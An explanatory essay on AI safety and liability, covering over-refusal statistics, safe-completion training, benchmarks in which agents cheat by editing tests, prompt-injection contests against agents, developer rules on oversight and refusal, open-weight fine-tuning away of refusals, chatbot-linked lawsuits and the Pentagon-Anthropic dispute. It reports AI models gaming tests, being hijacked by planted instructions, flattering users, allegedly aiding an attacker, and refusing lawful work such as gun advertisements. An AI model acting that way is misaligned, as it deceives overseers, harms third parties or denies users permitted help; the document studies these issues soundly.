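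A small error rate can produce many wrongful refusals, because most requests are legitimate. In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, so it blocks 95 harmful requests and 198 legitimate ones.

| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,702 |

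Of the 293 requests the filter blocks, 198, or about two-thirds, come from legitimate users. Testers could easily miss this. In a test with 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones, the same filter would block 4,750 harmful and 100 harmless, so only about 2% of its refusals would be mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 99% of the 10,000 real requests, while this one is right about 98% of them.

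Whether the filter is worth using depends on how serious the harm is. It turns away about two legitimate users for each harmful request it stops, which is worthwhile if the requests are for help with a nerve agent but not if they are for rude jokes. Making the filter stricter may worsen this ratio considerably. If a stricter version caught 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 6% of the others, it would stop four more harmful requests and turn away 396 more legitimate users, or 99 for each extra harmful request. A company could reasonably use the stricter filter for a few catastrophic subjects and the looser one for everything else.

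### Safe completions

Some requests can't be classified as harmless or harmful from their wording alone. A person who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be preparing a display or an attack. If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on a guess about the purpose.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to focus on whether an answer is safe instead of guessing the user's intent. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, which are multiplied to give the model's reward. With invented scores from 0 to 1, a full set of instructions might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General safety advice that refers the user to the manufacturer's manual might get 0.6 and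 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

The researchers compared OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained with the new method. Because those models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two versions of one model that differed only in the method. In both comparisons, the new method made answers more helpful and improved safety, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. The failures that remained were less severe.

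OpenAI graded its own models against its own policy, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that the training caused the difference. The method still has a drawback. A professional who designs firework displays needs the figure that the model withholds, and gets a partial answer where o3 might have given a full one. A test that counts only flat refusals would not detect this problem.

### Agents that cheat

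None of this shows whether a model does what it is told. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) measures one kind of disobedience by giving AI agents programming tasks in which the written instructions contradict the automatic tests. An agent that followed the instructions had to fail the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing special code to satisfy them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

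Newer models vary greatly in how often they cheat. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating by agents in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

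Two of Google's models cheated at very different rates, so knowing who developed an agent doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave. If an agent did 100 tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, the lowest rate found, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Everyday work may offer fewer temptations than these scenarios, or different ones.

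Cheating also spoils other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its surroundings. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer network could then overestimate the hazard.

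Agents may also follow instructions from the wrong person. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to hijack 22 agents in 44 scenarios, for instance by planting instructions in material the agent would read. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. That rate might be tolerable if each attacker had one try, but attackers can use software to try thousands of times. The Armatix smart gun was also vulnerable to unauthorized use, as a hacker showed by firing it with the help of magnets.

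### Two sets of rules

Developers have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that edits the tests it was told to pass would break the second requirement. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

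The new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives very high priority to human oversight. It asks the model to be "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. This is close to the "never" half of the controlled-use account. The constitution treats harm to other people largely as a matter of ethics, so a model that helped the password thief would be failing at ethics more than at safety in Anthropic's sense.

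But Anthropic's constitution doesn't require complete obedience. Claude may decline an instruction it finds seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic. It may object openly, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or resist being switched off.

The best argument for this is that obedient machines could make it easier to seize a country illegally. Anyone attempting that has always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, and that protection would be lost if obedient machines replaced them. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

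The argument against letting a model refuse orders is that it may be wrong. An official who refuses an order can be questioned, overruled or replaced by a colleague, but every copy of a model is likely to refuse the same order at once. The company that trained the model, which nobody elected, will also have shaped what it treats as seriously wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might err or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task, which Anthropic's rules also allow.

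Training a model on written rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic trains its models on the constitution, but Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about one in 25 of Gray Swan's runs.

### When anyone can have a copy

All these safeguards weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights and no longer controls the copies. A classifier like Meta's works only if whoever runs the copy installs it. If researchers find a serious flaw, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the old copies.

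People with the weights can also train the model further and weaken its refusals. A test of the model as released therefore shows how it responds to ordinary users, not how much harm a determined user could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. The test was sensible, but it could only show what OpenAI's own researchers managed at the time.

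Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may protect for longer than training the model to withhold it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. These models resisted later training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text much better than models with other safeguards did, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

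Open weights benefit outside researchers, who can examine the model, and users, who can keep their data private. Users also don't depend on a company's view of what they should be allowed to ask. Such dependence became an issue for American gun shops in autumn 2026.

### What chatbots should say about guns

In late September 2026, Everytown published a white paper, *Artificially Assisted Gun Violence*. *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots* (Knighton, 2026) reproduces the paper's main recommendations. Everytown wants chatbots to refuse to give specified kinds of unsafe information about firearms. It wants a "crisis response protocol" for users who have recently discussed guns and show signs of violent intent or self-harm. It also wants staff to review such conversations and companies to have stronger procedures for telling the police.

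The white paper also recommends that chatbots volunteer advice, and *Putting a Thumb on One Side of the Debate* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the list. Under these recommendations, chatbots would tell new owners to keep guns unloaded and locked up, point them to training that covers "the risks of keeping a gun in the home", and give accurate information about other ways to defend a home. Companies would give more weight to vetted information from credible sources when training their models.

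Both writers criticize gun control, but neither rejected the whole paper. Huffman found some good content in it but thought it went too far. Knighton, who writes for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, agreed that companies should do something about users in crisis and praised a ChatGPT setting that would alert him if his daughter talked about self-harm. But he didn't trust Everytown to define violence, because self-defense is violent too.

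Keane, general counsel of the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, had already attacked EveryShot, a database that Everytown builds with AI. "Artificial intelligence does not remove bias. It scales it," he wrote in *Everytown Warns Its Own AI-Powered Gun Crime Tracking Tool Data Isn’t Reliable*. A 2025 NSSF article on the troubles of gun blogs quoted a warning that "when tech platforms limit access to information, readers pay the price". Together, these statements suggest the industry would probably object to Everytown's advice for chatbots because a campaign group would be choosing what millions of people hear about a lawful product, though neither statement was about that advice.

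That objection is stronger for some of the advice than for the rest. The evidence that handguns at home raise the risk of suicide is fairly good, and so is the evidence for keeping guns away from children. But nobody has a reliable figure for the injuries that guns prevent, so a chatbot would be going beyond the research if it confidently told a worried householder to buy either a pistol or an alarm instead. The NRA-ILA (2026), the NRA's lobbying arm, had complained in February about liberal bias in chatbots' answers on gun policy. A rule about "credible sources" won't settle that complaint while the two sides disagree about which sources are credible. Checking a chatbot's sources is sensible whoever runs it, and Everytown advises users of its own gun-safety chatbot to do so.

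Two businesses then reported that ChatGPT had begun refusing to write gun advertisements. According to JPFO's *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report* (2026), it refused on 29 September to help the news site AmmoLand write a post about a discounted rifle, five days after completing one about ammunition. In October, a gun shop in Lima, Ohio, said that ChatGPT had refused to write a campaign for gold-plated Desert Eagle pistols, although it had written the shop's earlier campaigns. Knighton (2026) wrote in *Did OpenAI Change What ChatGPT Will and Won't Do Because of Everytown?* that ChatGPT had never refused him anything, but that he found the timing interesting.

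The timing is weak evidence that Everytown caused the refusals, because a day or so is very little time for a company to read a report and change its product. OpenAI updated its shopping rules on 29 September, and AmmoLand reports that they exclude guns and ammunition. But OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) cover product listings and merchants in the company's shopping service, not requests for help writing an advertisement. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question on different days. To find out whether anything had changed, someone would need to put a few hundred ordinary requests from gun shops to the versions from before and after that date and count the refusals.

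Companies are still under pressure to make their chatbots refuse more requests. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked the companies to stop chatbots from giving advice on modifying guns illegally, avoiding background checks and building untraceable guns. They also asked for a crisis protocol that users can't cancel by claiming to be role-playing, human review of risky conversations, and referral of serious threats to the police or mental health teams.

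Referrals to the police need care because real plans for a shooting are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of a million conversations about guns involve a real plan, and that a detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,009 conversations, of which fewer than 1% involve a real plan. Referring them all would lead to about 1,000 police visits to people with no such plan, such as hunters, novelists and worried parents. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that a person review each case first, and that companies report only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, without monitoring everyone's conversations.

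The prosecutors complained that OpenAI's rules never mention firearms and only vaguely prohibit using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use". Gun shops also have reason to dislike that wording, because "procurement", read literally, could cover a licensed dealer's advertisement as well as an illegal sale. A more specific rule could block instructions for making an untraceable gun and still let the shop in Lima advertise its pistols.

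## Lawsuits and bills that treat AI as a product

Prosecutors can ask AI companies for better safeguards, but a lawsuit can make a company pay damages for not having them. Since 2024, several American families have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots. Many of these suits rely on product liability law, but Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that courts have typically treated software as a service. If a chatbot is a service, the family can't use strict liability and has to prove that the company was careless. If it is a product, the court still has to decide whether it was defective when it gave its user what he asked for.

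### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and withdrew from ordinary life, and that some of the chats were sexual. In February 2024 he wrote to the chatbot about coming home to it, and moments after it replied encouragingly, he shot himself.

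Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it continue in her *Order* (2025). A judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

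She did decide that the app could be a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. A federal appeals court had refused when a plaintiff alleged that violent games and films had led someone to kill. But a Florida court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Conway applied the same distinction and treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

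The distinction between design and expression works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing any conversation, but less well for the stuttering, which is part of what the chatbot writes. Developers shape nearly everything a chatbot writes when they train it, so a family could call almost any harmful remark a design choice, and the company could reply that almost any of its design choices is expression.

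Conway also found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. They owed him this duty even though they did not have custody of him, as a hospital does of a patient.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person who hands a decision over to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In a post reproduced in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer answered with her colleague Eugene Volokh's example that Florida surely couldn't ban ChatGPT from criticising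 its governor. That is a good reason to give chatbots' output some protection, but it doesn't settle Garcia's case, because an age check doesn't single out an opinion as a ban on criticism does.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. The court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court papers did not disclose. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

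Sewell wanted an affectionate companion, and the app gave him one. He was also an authorised user by ordinary standards, since the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. On the controlled-use account, the app did little wrong if he was the person entitled to command it, but it failed if his parents were entitled to decide, because they had confiscated his phone and the app had no way to detect that. On the minimal-hazard account, the app was unsafe in either case. The gun was unsafe on that account too, and locking it away might also have saved him.

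### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026.

In *Complaint* (2026), Vandana Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. She alleges that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs, explained how they worked, and told him when the student union was busiest and how many victims would usually bring national news coverage. She lists several defects in ChatGPT and, for most of them, a safer design that she says was feasible.

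| Alleged defect | Safer design |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered questions that helped with an attack | Filters on both requests and answers |
| It didn't connect what Ikner said in different chats | Lasting memory, and training to recognise intent |
| It didn't flag his conversations for a person at OpenAI to review | Automatic escalation to human reviewers |
| It flattered him to keep him talking | Training against flattery |
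| OpenAI released it despite known risks | Longer tests, outside audits and delayed releases |

She pleads that ChatGPT fails both of the usual tests for a design defect, consumer expectations and risk against utility. She also alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT as OpenAI intended, "but in a malicious manner". This comes close to conceding that the chatbot did what its user wanted. Olen Kelley sued the maker of the revolver that a robber had shot him with, and his claim failed under the usual tests because the gun had done what its user wanted.

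That reasoning does not necessarily defeat Joshi's claim. Maryland's judges found that the revolver had not malfunctioned because its purpose was to wound people, and ChatGPT is not sold for that purpose. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to Claims Journal (2026). If OpenAI's rules define what ChatGPT is supposed to do, a chatbot that helped to plan a shooting has malfunctioned, even if the user got what he wanted. The consumer-expectations test is similarly ambiguous about whose expectations count. Ikner presumably got the answers he expected, so Joshi appeals to a reasonable consumer, who would not expect a chatbot to help with a massacre.

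The gun manufacturers would be harder to sue. Joshi's complaint does not name them as defendants, and the 2005 gun Act would probably protect them from a claim based on the attacker's crime. According to the complaint, the attacker's shotgun failed to fire and he went back to his car for a pistol. The shotgun's unreliability can only have made the people at the student union safer.

OpenAI's public defence is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and didn't encourage harm. This is persuasive for some of the answers, since any student could work out that a student union is busy at lunchtime. It is less persuasive for the conversations as a whole, which Joshi says would have alarmed "any thinking human".

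Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) disputes that too, arguing that most people who think about suicide never shoot anyone, that many people are curious about assassination attempts, and that someone who asks what would follow a shooting at FSU may be afraid of one. It also questions whether ChatGPT could remember the earlier chats. Joshi has some evidence that it could, because ChatGPT once mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian.

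Several weak warning signs can be strong evidence when combined. In an invented example, one user in a million is planning an attack, and each of five warning signs is ten times as common among attackers as among other people. A user who shows one sign has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker. If the signs are independent, a user who shows all five has about a 1 in 11 chance, which would justify asking a person to read the chats. But the signs are probably not independent, since a student writing an essay on school shootings could show three of them. A company can also only combine the signs if it keeps and analyses everyone's conversations.

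By late September, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She also expects OpenAI to rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, and argues that it doesn't apply because ChatGPT composes its own answers. No ruling on the request had appeared by early December 2026.

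### More suits, and a request to stop

Other families make similar claims. Ayanian describes suits against OpenAI over the suicides of Adam Raine, 16, and Zane Shamblin, 23, and over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, sued the company in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Another suit, covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT wrote a woman in North Carolina a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily argue that ChatGPT only repeated public facts.

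These cases differ in whether the victim used the product. Raine and Shamblin were users, and a company that sells to the public has long owed its customers some care. Chabba never used ChatGPT, so his position is closer to that of someone shot with a stranger's gun. The lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) notes that it is still unsettled whether a developer must look out for likely misuse.

Florida is also suing OpenAI, and is the first state to do so over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened a criminal investigation. The civil suit relies on consumer-protection law, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

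Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked a judge to temporarily halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Joshi wants compensation for a product that she says OpenAI could have designed better, whereas a halt would prevent new hazards from being created, regardless of who might have used them or how well they worked.

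### What the bills count as unsafe

Legislators could directly settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer over an unreasonable design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. A business that uses someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it.

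The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, drafted a bill for state legislatures to adopt, which it summarises in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with 10²⁶ operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if nobody controlled them. Courts would judge such a model by its mechanisms for human control, its safety and security protocols, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. A developer could never defend itself by saying that the model had "acted on its own".

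The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. This matters most for models with published weights. Developers can foresee that some users will train the refusals out of such a model, so they would probably stay liable for what followed. The bill's computing threshold is easier to criticise, because a model trained with slightly less computing would be exempt however dangerous it was, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing.

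Illinois SB 3444 would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by models that cost over $100 million in computing to train. A critical harm is one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage, for example when someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published its safety protocol and transparency reports. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

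| Proposal | What makes a developer liable | If the user intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | An unreasonable design, missing warnings or broken promises | Possibly liable, if a better design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Defects, judged partly by human control, safety protocols and testing | Possibly liable, under the state's existing product law |
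| Illinois SB 3444 | For critical harms, intent, recklessness or failure to publish | Protected if the developer meets the conditions |

None of these proposals is law yet. A state would still have to pass the institute's draft, and the other two bills will lapse if legislators don't pass them before the current Congress and Illinois legislature end their terms in January 2027.

### Two kinds of shield

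Like the 2005 gun Act, SB 3444 protects a company from lawsuits over what other people do with its product. The gun Act is broader in that it applies no matter how many people a criminal shoots. SB 3444 would not have affected Joshi's suit, since two deaths are far below its threshold. Oddly, the threshold means that a careless developer could have to pay the families if its model helped someone kill 90 people and injure nobody else, but not if it helped someone kill 110.

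The bigger difference is that the gun Act usually still lets victims sue over a defective design, whereas SB 3444 would protect developers even after some disasters that a model caused by itself, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Equivalent protection for a gunmaker would block lawsuits over a pistol that went off in its holster, if it hurt enough people to count as a disaster.

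In return for the shield, SB 3444 requires developers to publish reports, which could help outsiders spot a danger early. The gun Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish how they test their pistols. Another argument for the shield is practical. A disaster that killed thousands could bankrupt any developer, so the threat of paying for all the damage deters no more than the threat of losing the company. But that is a better argument for compulsory insurance, which would still compensate the victims, than for shielding a solvent company that was careless.

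### Europe's directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after its sale. Harm under the directive includes medically recognised damage to mental health.

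Several of the rules help claimants. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Under the American gun Act, by contrast, a deliberate criminal act can count as the only legal cause of an injury even when the gun was defective.

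However, it is unclear whether the directive covers claims like Joshi's. Its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer was only information or part of how the software works, much as Conway had to separate the app from its expressions.

Foreseeable use in the directive includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or by an operator who loses concentration. It does not include a mass shooting. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that governs what companies must do before harm occurs, goes further. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens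 job applicants, must assess and manage the risks of such misuse.

That definition doesn't require the behaviour to be excusable. A thief who uses a model to steal passwords is behaving badly but predictably. The ISO/IEC engineering guide uses almost the same phrase, although none of its examples involves a criminal. The AI Act has separate rules on systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models, and its introductory text explicitly mentions intentional misuse. Some developers are therefore expected under European law to plan for criminal misuse, but they don't necessarily have to pay for the harm it causes.

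### Would liability make models safer or less useful?

The best argument for liability is that developers can do the most to prevent harm. As the Future of Life Institute stresses, they choose the training data, tests and safeguards, while a small firm that builds an app on a model can rarely inspect or repair the model. But developers use contract clauses to pass responsibility to such firms, and the institute's bill would void those clauses.

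Critics worry about what developers would do out of fear of liability. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected to Conway's ruling. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) notes that civil liability can threaten First Amendment rights just as regulation can. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also allows that early victories like Garcia's may lead nowhere.

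Liability can deprive the public of a useful service even when it wouldn't bankrupt the developer. Suppose answering questions about guns earns a company $1 million a year, is worth $20 million to hunters, novelists and other users, and leads to $5 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $4 million a year and stop answering, although the answers do $15 million more good than harm.

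Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly for this reason. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court can count the benefits to other people when it decides what was reasonable. The company in the example could keep answering as long as it took reasonable precautions. But juries would have to decide what is reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

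Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would therefore make some cases easier to bring. If a model did something closely analogous to a deliberate wrong or a crime, such as emptying a stranger's bank account, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, the victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Uthmeier has said that if ChatGPT were a person it would face murder charges over the FSU shooting, and a court that agreed could apply the same rule to that case. OpenAI would answer that a person commits no crime by giving public facts to someone whose plans they don't know.

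### Why a company might not look

Society depends heavily on AI companies to discover what their own models can do, but the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating or disclosing it. Ramakrishnan considers this the most disturbing problem, and no change to the liability rules would remove it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the incentive not to investigate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $50 million of harm and would cost $30 million to fix. If the company never investigates, victims have little evidence and win only 10% of the time, so it expects to pay $1 million. If it investigates and finds the flaw, its records will help victims win 80% of the time. Leaving the flaw unfixed would then cost it an expected $40 million, so it makes the $30 million repair. Since there is a 20% chance of needing that repair, investigating costs $6 million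 on average, even if the tests are free. By not looking, the company saves an expected $5 million, and the public bears an expected $10 million of harm that $6 million would have prevented.

Joshi's complaint shows how such records can count against a company. She alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that one of its models was sycophantic and manipulative, and released it anyway. If true, this is fair evidence of the kind victims need. Remington's minutes about its faulty rifles gave victims similar evidence. But another company's lawyers could see either case as a reason to keep worries out of writing.

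Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself. In the example, a company certain to lose every justified case would expect to pay $10 million if it didn't test, so it would test. Strict liability also helps, because victims don't have to show what the company knew. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which can be hard when the attacker also relied on search engines, books and friends.

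Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or credibly neutral outside experts should have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. The conditions in SB 3444 are a weak substitute because they would reward a developer for publishing reports even if it hadn't looked very hard for risks.

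## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of its supply chain. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon argued that a model that might refuse an order puts soldiers in danger, while Anthropic argued that some jobs were too dangerous to give to Claude. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute, one for each side.

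### How the two sides fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for national security customers were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

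In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with him, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

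On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

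Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Five days later Anthropic challenged both labels in court. It filed one case in San Francisco and the other in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under the second law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

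### Two laws, two rulings

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling on the label | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

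Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users type. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

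Lin read the law as aimed at secret acts, and she saw no reason to expect a company that argued openly about a contract to sabotage its product in secret. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. It kept discussing uses for Anthropic's Mythos model after calling the company a threat. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also said that the label would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, where a saboteur could do a lot of damage.

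In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the other law much more broadly. In his reading, it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show a bad motive. Katsas didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't reassure him, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train those too. He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

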